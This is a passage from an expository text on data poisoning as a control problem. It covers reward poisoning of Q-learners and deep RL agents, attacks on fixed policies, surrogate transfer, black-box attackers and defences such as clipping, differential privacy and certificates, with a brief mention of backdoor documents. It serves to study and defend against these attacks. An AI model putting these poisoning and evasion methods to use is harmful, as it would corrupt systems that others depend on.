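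Attacks on the recorded states are harder to optimise because they change the estimates of A and B. For example, suppose the true system is s(t+1) = 1.2s(t) + a(t), and an engineer designs a controller that brings the state to zero in one step. In the engineer's two noiseless records, s = 1 with no input led to a next state of 1.2, and s = 0 with an input of 1 led to a next state of 1.

The engineer correctly infers A = 1.2 and B = 1, and chooses a = −1.2s. If an attacker changes the second recorded outcome from 1 to 0.5, the input looks half as strong as it is, so the engineer doubles the correction to a = −2.4s. The real system then follows s(t+1) = −1.2s(t) and swings further from zero at each step.

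More generally, if the attacker changes that outcome to b, the state is multiplied by 1.2 − 1.2/b at each step. The system is unstable at b = 0.5 and at b = 6.5, but stable at the midpoint, b = 3.5. The set of successful attacks is therefore not convex, even though the system is linear and has a single state. As in the feature attack on the gradient learner, a local solver may settle on a larger change than necessary.

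The learner may also be the adversary. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, an adversary designs a controller from data, and a defender corrupts that data.

### Poisoning rewards during learning

An online reinforcement learner collects data and improves its policy at the same time. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and updates one entry at each step:

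Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + u + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′))

where α is the learning rate and u is the attacker's change to the reward r. The learner usually takes the action with the largest Q, and with probability ε it picks one at random. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, treat the attack as a control problem whose state combines the current step (s, a, r, s′) with the entire Q-table. Each change must stay between −Δ and Δ, and the attacker minimises the number of steps at which the table disagrees with the target policy.

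Whether the attack can succeed depends first on Δ. Adding Δ to every reward forever raises every Q by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). No attack can push an estimate further than this in the long run, so it can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) between two actions. Let D be the largest amount by which the target action's true Q falls short of the best action's in any state. Zhang and colleagues prove two thresholds:

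- If Δ is below (1 − γ)D/2, the learner eventually rejects the target policy in at least one state.
- If Δ is above (1 + γ)D/2, an attack exists that enforces the target policy at all but a finite number of steps.

At γ = 0.9 the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and the theory does not establish whether an attack can succeed between them. In the two-state example above, D is 1, so the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. Changing every reward by just over 0.5 is enough in that example, so reaching the upper threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

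How quickly an attack succeeds depends on whether the attacker watches the learner. A non-adaptive attacker chooses each change to the reward from the current step alone, which amounts to replacing the environment's reward function with another fixed one. The attacker must then wait until the learner has explored enough to discover the best policy under the new rewards. Random exploration can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states, because reaching a distant state may require a long run of lucky actions.

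An adaptive attacker also looks at the Q-table. It can temporarily reward the agent for moving towards a target state, where the attacker wants a particular action, then teach that action and move on to the next target. Zhang and colleagues' attack starts with the target states farthest from where the agent begins, so that it rarely has to lead the agent back through a state where it has already taught an action. Crossing such a state may require the agent to pick the needed action at random, which has probability ε divided by the number of actions. The bound on the attack's duration therefore grows exponentially with the number of target states, but only polynomially with the size of the environment if there are few targets and Δ is large enough.

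The test environment was a corridor of five states with a goal at the right end. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the left wall whenever it was in the leftmost state. The learner's policy differed from the target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the non-adaptive attack and 30.4 under the adaptive attack. These figures exaggerate the value of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could make changes of up to 1 and the non-adaptive attacker only up to 0.2. When the limit, Δ, was 0.1 for both, adaptive attacks were no better.

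With Δ = 2 for both types of attack, the cost of the best non-adaptive attacks found grew roughly exponentially with corridor length, up to 12 states, while the cost of adaptive attacks grew linearly. This supports the claim that non-adaptive attacks are slow, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on how long such an attack takes, so it doesn't prove that every non-adaptive attack needs exponential time.

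The Q-table made the state too large for anyone to solve the control problem exactly in these tests, so Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker by deep reinforcement learning. On its own, this attacker never taught the agent every target action in any of four tasks, probably because it rarely found the states that mattered. When it started from the hand-built attack, it cut the time needed in one task from about 1,000 steps to 500. The attackers in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) and *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) work without the Q-table and know neither the learner's algorithm nor the environment.

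### A fixed policy keeps the problem small

If the victim has stopped learning, the attacker's state no longer needs to include the Q-table. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the previous section's decision process for falsified observations to an attacker who can also change the environment's true state and the agent's actions and rewards.

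Their construction divides each time step into four moments:

1. The environment reaches a state, which the attacker may change.
2. The environment produces an observation, which the attacker may change before the agent sees it.
3. The agent chooses an action, which the attacker may change before it takes effect.
4. The environment produces a reward, which the attacker may change before the agent receives it.

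The attacker's state records only what has happened so far within the current step, and the attacker can discard this record when the next step begins. The size of the attacker's decision process is therefore polynomial in the size of the environment, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker does not change them. Standard planning methods then find an optimal attack in polynomial time.

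The four moments also keep the attacker's problem linear when the policy and the environment are both linear, so efficient methods for linear decision processes apply. This works because each transition involves only the policy or only the environment. The formula for falsified observations multiplied the policy's probabilities by the environment's, and the product of two linear functions is quadratic.

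McMahan and colleagues tested attacks on an agent that had 20 steps to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. Entering lava lowered its score by 20. The attacker could act only in two regions of the grid. The agent scored 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified its position, and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. When the attacker moved the agent instead, the score fell only to 0, because the agent could leave the lava immediately.

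For this grid, with 100 cells and five actions, the attacker's decision process needs about 60,000 states per time step if the attacker leaves rewards unchanged. A Q-learner on the same grid would add a table of 500 numbers to the state, far too many for exact planning. The method also covers policies that remember a limited history, but the computation it needs grows with the size of a full list of histories and the policy's response to each. A learner responds to its whole history, which would make that list impossibly long.

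### When rewards cannot be poisoned cheaply

The bandit attack needed little reward manipulation because the attacker could lower one arm's rewards without changing the target's. This approach fails if the learner uses what it learns about one action to judge another. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector φ(s, a) for each state and action. The expected reward is φ·θ, and the learner must estimate θ.

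They call an environment attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner (one whose average loss from suboptimal choices tends to zero) follow the target policy in almost all of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To test this, they look for altered reward parameters θ† that give the target policy the largest possible lead ε over other actions, under three conditions:

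- The target action's Q must exceed every other action's by at least ε in each state that the target policy visits.
- The reward for the target action in those states must stay the same, so that the attacker pays nothing while the learner obeys.
- The length of θ† must stay within a fixed bound.

This problem is convex because, as in the batch attack, fixing the target policy makes Q linear in the reward parameters. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest ε is positive.

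Some environments can resist attack. Suppose a bandit has one feature, with value 0.5 for the target arm and 1 for the other arm, and θ = 1, so the arms' rewards are 0.5 and 1. If the attacker keeps the target's reward at 0.5, θ† must be 1, and the learner's estimate of the other arm's reward is then 1. The target's lead is therefore −0.5. The attacker could succeed only by also altering the target's reward in nearly every round.

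A second feature can remove this protection. Let the target arm have features (0.5, 0), the other arm (0.8, 0.6), and θ = (1, 0), so their expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. The attacker can use θ† = (1, −1), which leaves the target's reward at 0.5 and lowers the other arm's to 0.2. The target then leads by 0.3, and the bandit attack again works with little manipulation.

"Robust" here means only that at least one standard learner can't be steered with little tampering. The proof doesn't show that every learner is safe. The paper also offers a formula that would make the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues exact for environments with a finite table of states. The threshold can't be exact for an attacker limited only in the size of each change, because changes of just over 0.5 succeeded in the two-state example, where the threshold was 0.95.

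Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theorem on less artificial problems by training linear representations of three simulated control tasks, including a running robot and a pendulum. They classified 100 representations of each task as attackable and 100 as robust, then ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the representations classified as attackable and failed on 88% to 93% of those classified as robust.

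The predictions were accurate, but they describe the learned representation more than the task. Training runs on the same task produced some attackable representations and some robust ones, and the paper gives no guarantee for the original nonlinear environment. A designer who wanted to use this protection would have to check the features the learner uses, and repeat the check for each policy an attacker might want.

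## What the attacker knows

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need to know an environment's features, transition probabilities and rewards to decide whether the environment is attackable. Most of the attacks described so far require at least as much information. Real attackers usually know less, and the control problem they face depends on what they don't know.

### Six kinds of knowledge

To plan the best possible attack, an attacker would need to know the form of the learner's update rule, its hyperparameters (settings such as η and λ), the learner's current parameters, the distribution of the clean data, the data items still to come, and the defender's detector.

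| Missing knowledge | Control problem | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Future data | Stochastic | Plans for the average over possible futures |
| Data distribution | Stochastic, with an estimated distribution | Estimates the distribution from recorded items |
| Current model | Partially observed | Infers the parameters from whatever is visible |
| Hyperparameters | Adaptive | Estimates them during the attack and replans |
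| Update rule | Reinforcement learning, or robust | Experiments on the learner, or prepares for the worst plausible rule |
| Detector | Robust | Stays within the strictest plausible limit |

When the attacker doesn't know the learner's update rule, Zhu gives two options, reinforcement learning and robust control. Reinforcement learning requires an attacker who can feed the learner inputs and observe what happens. Robust control doesn't require this access, but it sacrifices some performance to guard against cases that may never occur.

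NIST's whitebox, graybox and blackbox categories combine these kinds of knowledge into a single scale. A whitebox attacker knows all the training data and may also know the defences. This definition suits a model trained once on a fixed dataset. When a model learns from a live stream, some of the training data don't exist yet, so no attacker fully meets the definition.

Researchers also use the labels differently. Zhang and colleagues describe knowledge of the update rule and the current model as classic whitebox assumptions, but their attacker doesn't know the data distribution, which makes it graybox by NIST's standard. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) divides the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Its "black-box" attacker knows the features and ideally has data from the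 same source as the victim's, both of which NIST lists as common graybox assumptions. A claim that a blackbox attack works is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker was given.

### Unknown settings, parameters and detectors

Not knowing one of the learner's settings can hinder the attacker only slightly. In the three-step attack on the running mean, the attacker sent items of about 0.38, 0.76 and 1.52 to a learner with η = 0.5. If η is actually 0.4, the same fixed list leaves the mean at 0.85 instead of 1. The feedback policy computed for η = 0.5 reaches 0.88, because it responds to the current mean but overestimates how far the next item will move it.

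An attacker who can see the mean does better by estimating η. The first item moves the mean from 0 to 0.15, which is 0.4 times the item, so η must be 0.4. Replanning with this value brings the mean to exactly 1 at a total cost of 4.25. The total cost would have been 4.20 if the attacker had known η from the start.

Suppose the attacker knows η but can't see the mean. If it knows every item the learner receives, it can run its own copy of the learner. Each item multiplies the error in its guess of the starting mean by 1 − η, so at η = 0.5 an error of 1 falls to 0.125 after three items. At η = 0.01 the error takes 69 items to halve. Copying a neural network is less reliable, because two networks with different starting weights can end up as different models after training on the same data.

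An attacker who doesn't know the detector should be cautious rather than try to estimate it, at least if the first alarm ends the attack. Suppose the defender of the running mean (again with η = 0.5) rejects any change above some limit that the attacker doesn't know. The plan that takes the least effort, measured by the sum of squared changes, has a largest change of 1.52. Three equal changes of 1.14 keep the largest change as small as possible while still reaching the target, but they raise the effort by 29%, from 3.05 to 3.92. In return, the attack also succeeds if the limit is between 1.14 and 1.52. If the limit is below 1.14, no three-step plan works.

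### Estimating the data distribution

The online attacker that Zhang and colleagues studied plans with a distribution P̂ estimated from recorded items, while the real items come from P. They prove that its expected discounted cost exceeds the optimum by at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²

where C is the highest possible running cost per step (the lowest is 0), and ε is the sum, over all possible items, of the absolute difference between their probabilities under P̂ and P.

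The bound follows from three steps:

1. Take any fixed policy and compare its expected cost under P̂ and P. Replacing one distribution with the other shifts ε/2 of the probability from some items to others. The remaining cost always lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ), so the shift changes its expected value by at most (ε/2) × C/(1 − γ), and discounting by one step multiplies this by γ.
2. The same error can arise at every later step. Adding up the discounted errors multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ), so the attacker misjudges the policy's cost by at most γCε/(2(1 − γ)²).
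3. The attacker can make this mistake twice. It may underestimate the cost of the policy it chooses and overestimate the cost of the best one. Two errors of this size give the bound.

With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and C = 1, the bound is 9,900ε. A policy's total cost cannot exceed C/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. If the stream had only two possible items, that would require the attacker to know each one's probability to within half a percentage point.

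For a source with N distinct items, Zhang and colleagues show that n recorded items give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ 2√(ln(2^(N+1)/δ) / (2n))

For 100 distinct items and 95% confidence, reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 1.5 million recorded items. In the experiments, 1,000 recorded items were enough for attacks nearly as effective as the clairvoyant attacker's.

Most of this discrepancy comes from the first bound. With 1,000 records of 100 equally likely items, ε is typically about 0.25, and lowering that to 0.01 would take roughly 600,000 records. The attack must therefore work well even when the estimated distribution is quite wrong.

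This is because step 1 allows for a single item to decide whether the attacker's remaining cost is 0 or 100. In the experiments, η was 0.01, so one item barely changed the model. If the identity of the next item could change the remaining cost by at most 1, the same three steps would give a bound of 99ε, or about 25 at ε = 0.25. That bound is still loose, but it is informative with only 1,000 records.

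For the linear learners with quadratic costs discussed earlier, the attacker needs to know even less, because the best policy depends on the clean labels only through their average. Estimating that average to within a few percent of the labels' spread takes about 1,000 records, whether there are 100 possible items or a million.

An attacker who needs the whole distribution will find it much harder to estimate when the data are continuous. Zhang and colleagues cite a standard result for kernel density estimation, which smooths the recorded items into a distribution. The error falls in proportion to n^(−s/(d+2s)), where n is the number of recorded items, d is the number of features and s reflects how smooth the distribution is. With 30 features and s = 2, halving the error takes about 131,000 times as many items.

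### Learning the dynamics by observation

Chen and Zhu tested an attacker who knew neither the environment's dynamics nor the forecaster's model. Their method is system identification followed by planning. The attacker first watches without interfering. Then, at every step, it does the following:

1. Fit a linear model of the environment by least squares, using 15 recent transitions. The model predicts the next value from the last three values and a constant, so it has four unknown coefficients.
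2. Fit a linear model of the forecaster in the same way, using the forecasts it has seen.
3. Plan five steps ahead with LQR as if both models were correct, carry out the first action, and repeat.

The true environment was nonlinear,

s(t+1) = 2s(t)/(1 + 0.8s(t)²) + u(t) + noise

and the attacker wanted every forecast of the next value to be 2. Over 100 trials of 50 steps, its mean cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who knew both models. The attacker needed 17 steps of observation before it could fit anything. In the trial that Chen and Zhu plotted, the forecasts then swung erratically between steps 20 and 25 before settling near the target.

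The comparison understates how much ignorance hurts the attacker, because Chen and Zhu made the informed attacker wait for the first 17 steps too, although it could have started at once. Without an attack, the series settles near 1.12, and a forecaster fitted to it predicts about the same value. Each forecast misses the attacker's target by about 0.88, which adds up to a cost of roughly 12 over the waiting period. Both reported costs are far lower, so they presumably exclude that period.

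The erratic steps probably have a related cause. At 1.12 the slope of the environment's rule is zero, so the next value hardly depends on the current one. To get a forecast of 2, the attacker has to push the series well away from 1.12, into a region where the dynamics are different and the attacker has almost no data. The models improve only after the attack has produced observations there.

This attacker knew that its input adds directly to the next value, so it could learn the rest by watching. Without that knowledge, it could not learn the effects of its own actions just by watching. It would have to make trial changes, which take effort and might attract attention.

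The number of observations the attacker needs also grows with the number of parameters in the learner. If a learner has d parameters and its dynamics are linear but otherwise unknown, the matrix that maps one parameter vector to the next has d² entries. Each observed update provides d equations, so the attacker needs at least d updates. Learning the dynamics from observations is infeasible for a network with 450,000 parameters unless the attacker already knows most of the structure of the updates, for example that the learner uses gradient descent on a known loss.

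An attacker that uses reinforcement learning does not need to fit a model of the dynamics, because it learns from the results of its own trials. The first version of *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* claimed that its learned policy would therefore work for blackbox attackers, but Zhang and colleagues never tested this. They trained the policy in a simulation that used the victim's true update rule, and the policy took the victim's current parameters as an input. The version published in 2020 no longer makes the claim.

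The claim would be hard to demonstrate on a deployed learner, because training by trial and error usually takes many runs and an attacker can't reset the learner after each failed one.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who can't observe the victim can train a substitute, called a surrogate model. The attacker computes a whitebox attack on the surrogate and then uses it on the victim. The attack "transfers" if it also works on the victim.

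Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. A whitebox attacker who can move the input by a distance r moves it along g, which raises the victim's loss by about r‖g‖. An attacker with a surrogate moves the input along ĝ, which raises the victim's loss by about

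r × (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖

The second quantity divided by the first is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

For example, the linear classifier in the section on test-time attacks scored images by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and the image (1, 1) was a distance of 1 from the boundary. Suppose the attacker's surrogate scores images by 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.96, so an attacker following the surrogate's gradient has to move the image by 1/0.96, or about 1.04, to reach the real boundary. That is only about 4% farther than if the attacker knew the real weights. If the surrogate's weights are (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and moving the image along the surrogate's gradient doesn't change the real score.

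The attacker doesn't know where the real boundary is, though. A move of length 1 takes the image to the surrogate's boundary but leaves the real score at 0.2. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole permitted distance to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, rather than looking for the smallest change that fools it.

They identify two other factors. One is the size of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖, which limits the damage from any small change, however good the surrogate is. Strong regularisation tends to reduce this gradient. The other is how much the loss changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample. If the peaks of the loss move each time, an attack tuned to one of them will probably miss the victim's. Simple surrogates vary less, so they usually work better, even against complicated victims.

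In the digit experiments, the victim and the surrogate trained on separate sets of 5,900 images of 8s and 9s, and the attacker made no queries. Demontis and colleagues also used data on Android malware and faces, and victims ranging from linear classifiers to random forests and neural networks. They report that the results support the analysis for both evasion and poisoning.

For poisoning, the relevant gradient describes how the victim's loss on clean data changes when the attacker alters a training item. This depends on how the learner responds to that item during training, so poison made against one learner transfers to another only if both respond to it in similar ways. Demontis and colleagues consider poison much harder to transfer when it is meant to do general damage than when it is meant to change a few chosen predictions.

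The cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing it requires the victim's gradient, and an attacker who had that wouldn't need a surrogate. The linear approximation also becomes less reliable as the changes get larger.

Later work supports the idea that poison can transfer to a model the attacker has never seen. The attack in *MetaPoison* often worked on newly trained victims. It averages over surrogate networks, which directly addresses the variation between them. The simple backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues tested required no surrogate, so an attacker with that goal did not need to know the model.

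### Unknown learners in unknown environments

An attacker on a reinforcement learner may know neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this attacker can still do almost as well as one with full knowledge, under conditions where exploration takes little effort.

The paper considers L learners that enter the same environment one after another, each for T steps. The attacker sees their states, actions and rewards, and can change the rewards. The attacker's cost is the average size of the changes per step, plus a penalty κ for every step at which a learner departs from the target policy. The attacker otherwise knows only that the learners are efficient enough to take clearly inferior actions on a vanishing share of steps.

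An attacker with full knowledge can use a formula to find the smallest attack that leaves the target actions' rewards unchanged. The attacker reduces every other action's reward by the amount by which that action beats the target action, assuming the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The attacker also subtracts a safety margin, which is larger in states the learner rarely visits. In the earlier two-state example, where staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, an attacker who wants the learner always to move subtracts 1 plus the margin from the reward for staying.

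An attacker without this knowledge can use an attack called U2, which has two phases. In the first, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. All actions are then equally good, but the learner's data can't rule out that a rarely tried action is slightly better, so an efficient learner has to keep trying everything. The attacker records what happens and so obtains data on every state and action without controlling the learner's movements.

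In the second phase, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with its records and looks for reward changes that would enforce the target policy in all of them. This is a robust control problem. An attack succeeds in a given environment if it subtracts at least the amount the formula gives for that environment, so the robust attack subtracts the largest amount the formula gives for any of these environments.

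The resulting attack subtracts more than necessary, but the excess adds to the attacker's cost only when a learner departs from the target policy. Suppose this happens on 1% of steps, κ is 1, and uncertainty doubles the subtraction from 1 to 2. The average cost per step then rises only from 0.02 to 0.03.

Exploration has a higher cost. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coin flips change them by an average of 0.5 per step, and the attacker incurs a further cost of κ whenever the learner doesn't follow the target policy. The assumption of many learners keeps the average cost of exploration low. For example, exploring with 10 learners out of 1,000 adds at most 1% of (0.5 + κ) to the average cost. An attacker with a single victim can't spread the cost over other learners.

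The theory also assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability, which rules out environments where a learner can reach some states only by choosing certain actions. A learner that explores inefficiently would weaken the guarantee too, because the attacker depends on the learner to collect the data.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who changes the agent's actions and sees only the states, actions and rewards that pass between agent and environment. It treats the optimal attack as too hard to compute and instead analyses simple strategies, first for an attacker who fully knows the environment and then for one who doesn't.

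For larger problems, the evidence is mostly experimental. Sun and Huang's 2020 attack targets deep learners that adjust their policies by gradient steps. According to *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, it performed strongly against several standard algorithms but had no comparable theory behind it. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) steered deep learners towards various target policies on a limited budget, without knowing the environment or the algorithm. They prove that their attack is optimal, but only within their own framework and under certain conditions.

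In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) let the attacker change the environment's transitions as well as its rewards. The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it estimates gradients from samples and improves its plan by gradient descent. They tested the attack in a maze, so it is unclear how many samples a larger environment would require.

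### When ignorance costs little

A lack of knowledge creates statistical difficulty, which depends on how many observations the attacker needs. Computational difficulty depends on how much calculation remains once the attacker has the information. The global solver that failed to certify any of its 128 attacks on logistic regression had all the relevant data, so its difficulty was purely computational. Chen and Zhu's blackbox attacker needed only small calculations at each step and mainly lacked observations.

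The bound for an attacker who estimates the data distribution covers only the error from that estimate. It assumes that the attacker finds the best policy for the estimated problem, which neither of Zhang and colleagues' methods is guaranteed to do.

Not knowing the learner's parameters can also make the attacker's computation harder, because the attacker has to plan with a probability for each possible set of values. Even for a single parameter divided into a hundred values, the attacker's state consists of a hundred probabilities instead of one number. Linear learners with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise are again an exception. For these, the attacker can estimate the parameters and then apply the LQR rule to the estimate, and it loses nothing by separating the two tasks.

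How much an error matters depends on the attacker's goal. In the ridge regression example, the attacker weighed the distance to w = 1 against the change to one label, and its best label was 1.5. If the attacker believes λ is 2 when λ is really 1, it chooses a label of 1.62, and its objective rises from 0.125 to 0.132, about 5%. The objective is almost flat near the best choice, so even a large error in λ does little harm. An attacker that must hit w = 1 exactly would choose a label of 3 under the same mistaken belief, and the learner would end at w = 1.5.

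When attacking a sequential learner, the attacker can correct its mistakes by comparing each update with its prediction, as it did with the unknown η. When attacking a batch learner, it sees the effect of its data only after training has finished, and can use what it learns only if the victim trains again.

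## Defences that limit the attacker's control

Zhu suggests that limiting the attacker's controllability over the learner may be a generic defence, but doesn't develop the idea. The running mean is a good test case because its controllability is a single number, the Gramian W.

### Making the learner harder to move

As calculated earlier, moving the running mean by 1 over a long horizon requires a control effort of at least 1/W = (2 − η)/η from the attacker, so a smaller learning rate η increases the effort required.

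| Learning rate η | Attacker's lowest cost | Items needed to absorb 90% of a genuine change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 230 |

The learner can't tell a genuine change from an attack, so a setting that slows one also slows the other. But a smaller η makes the estimate steadier, because W is also the fraction of the clean items' random variation that remains in the estimate. If the clean data rarely change, the defender gives up little by choosing a smaller η.

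A small learning rate limits how fast the mean moves, but not how far. Suppose the clean items are all 0 and an attacker supplies a share ε of the items, at random moments, always with the value M. The mean then settles around εM whatever the learning rate.

Clipping limits how far the attacker can move the mean. Suppose the learner treats any item more than 1 away from its current mean as if it were exactly 1 away. The mean then settles around ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.11 for ε = 0.1, however extreme the poisoned items are. This limit disappears if the attacker supplies more than half of the items. Clipping also slows the learner's response to large genuine changes. With η = 0.1, if the clean data jump from 0 to 10, the mean takes 90 items to reach 9, compared with 22 without clipping.

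A filter that discards distant items shrinks the attacker's constraint set U. For the running mean, halving the permitted range halves the distance the attacker can reach. But if the clean data jump outside the range, the filter discards every item at the new level and the learner never adapts. If the filter moves with the mean, as in Kloft and Laskov's work, an attacker can also keep its items just inside the permitted range.

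Averaging over all past data also makes the learner harder for an attacker to shift, but it slows the learner's response to real changes. After averaging 1,000 items, the learner needs another 1,000 at a new level to move halfway to that level. It recovers just as slowly from poisoned data it received early.

### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits the influence of each item for a much wider range of learners. It was originally meant to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data. A differentially private learner adds randomness to training, so that changing one item multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^α. Privacy researchers call this parameter ε. A smaller α means stronger privacy.

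Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a limit on poisoning from this definition. Suppose the attacker's cost is never negative, like the distance to a target model. Changing one item can lower the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by at most a factor of e^α, so it can lower the expected cost by at most the same factor. Altering k items amounts to k such changes, which gives

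expected cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kα) × expected cost on clean data

At α = 0.1, altering one item can lower the attacker's cost by just under 10%, altering ten can lower it by 63%, and lowering it by 90% takes at least 24. If the attacker wants to raise a loss instead, altering k items can multiply that loss by at most e^(kα).

The limit depends on the number of altered items, not on their share of the dataset. An attacker with 1% of the data controls 10 items out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million, and at the same α faces practically no limit in the larger dataset. A defender can compensate by lowering α, but this requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. A common relaxation of differential privacy, which allows each probability a small extra difference δ, gives weaker protection. With enough altered items, its bound no longer rules out an attacker's cost of zero.

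Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression. Their attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not its values, so it follows gradients computed for random draws of the noise. On 317 points in a plane, with α = 0.1, altering ten points achieved little, but the attacks became more effective as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100. On data about 1,598 wines, with much weaker privacy (α = 1), altering 100 records was enough to raise the predicted quality of a poor wine.

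The attacks reduced the attacker's cost by less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose, because it ignores how the specific learner works, or that better attacks may exist. The bound is weak at these sizes, since with α = 0.1 and 100 altered items it allows the attacker to eliminate more than 99.99% of its cost.

### Certificates against attackers who adapt

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* bounds a learner's long-run average loss on an endless data stream, where an attacker watches the learner and poisons each item with probability ε. A bound that weakens with every poisoned item would eventually become useless on such a stream, because the number of poisoned items keeps growing. The attacker must choose the poisoned items from a permitted set, which represents the effects of normalisation or an outlier filter.

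The attacker's best policy solves a control problem, but the defender needs only an upper bound on what that policy achieves. Choose any function V of the parameters, and let B be the largest value, over all parameters w and all permitted items, of

loss(w) + (average of V at the next parameters) − V(w)

No attacker can then keep the average loss above B. At every step, the loss is at most B plus the current V minus the expected value of V at the next step. Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels all the V terms except the first and the last. Dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, provided V stays bounded.

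For example, take the running mean with η = 0.5, clean items of 0, and ε = 0.1. The poisoned items must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is w². With V(w) = 1.6w², the expression is largest when the attacker sends 1, and for positive w it equals

0.04 + 0.08w − 0.2w²

This peaks at w = 0.2, so B = 0.048. The best attack always sends 1 and achieves an average loss of 0.04. Choosing V(w) = (4/3)w² + (2/15)|w| would give a bound of exactly 0.04, because it matches the attacker's value function from dynamic programming. A worse choice of V gives a looser but still valid bound.

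In the same calculation, setting the learning rate η to 0.1 reduces the average loss under the best attack to about 0.015, but no learning rate brings it below 0.01, the square of the average shift εM.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* restricts V to quadratic functions, which makes the best bound much easier to compute. It then tunes the learner to minimise the loss on clean data plus a multiple of the certificate, averaged over datasets similar to the one the learner will face.

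The first test was mean estimation in 20 dimensions, with noise added to each update as the defence. The method chose the noise using ten distributions and was then tested on 50 new ones. The paper reports significantly lower error under attack with the noise than without it.

The reported gain from adding noise is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas. Because the update is linear, an attacker who sends the same items shifts the mean by the same amount on average with or without noise, and the noise adds variance to the squared error. The noise also appears in the certificate only in a term that raises the bound, so the bound should be lowest with no noise. The gain needs another explanation, perhaps a weakness in the simulated attacker.

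The classification results have a clearer basis, because the defence is regularisation, which confines the weights of a linear classifier. If no item is longer than 1, weights that start within 1/λ of the origin always stay within that distance, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The tests used λ from 0.003 to 0.06, which gives radii from 333 down to about 17. A stronger penalty also shrinks the weights when nobody is attacking.

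The experiments used images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, two classes at a time, with 1% to 5% of the items poisoned. For the digits, the method tuned η and λ on pairs such as 4 and 9, then tested the learner on 1 and 7. The losses under three simple attacks always stayed below the certificates. A further test used a linear model that predicts how people rate a chatbot's answers. In that test, badly chosen settings led to higher certificates and more damage from the attacks.

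None of the three attacks involves planning ahead, so they may be far from the worst case, and the certificates may be far above it. The guarantee assumes that poison arrives at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can send a concentrated burst. Even when the long-run average is low, there can be a short period of serious harm.

### How much error no learner can avoid

Better tuning can't remove every effect of poisoning. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, consider an attacker who sees the training data and one test item, and alters a fraction ε of the data to make the learner misclassify that item. "Agnostic" means that even the best classifier available to the learner may make mistakes. The learner's excess error is how much more often it errs than that classifier.

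For every learner, some data distribution and attacker force an excess error of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors, until the error reaches a constant. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way.

When d = 1, the learner sees many tosses of a biased coin and has to predict one more. The attacker knows how that last toss landed and can alter 1% of the tosses the learner sees, so ε = 0.01 and √ε = 0.1.

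1. A good learner should almost always predict tails if the chance of heads is 0.4, and heads if it is 0.6.
2. Its probability of predicting heads therefore has to rise from about 0 to about 1 across a range of 0.2.
3. The attacker can make the coin look biased by 0.01 more or less than it is, a window of 0.02. Ten such windows cover the range, so in at least one of them the learner's probability rises by about 0.1 or more.
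4. If the coin's real bias is in the middle of that window, the attacker makes heads look less likely when the last toss was heads, and more likely when it was tails. This raises the error rate by at least 0.04 above the best possible.

A learner could change its prediction more gradually to weaken the attack, but it would then make more mistakes on clean data.

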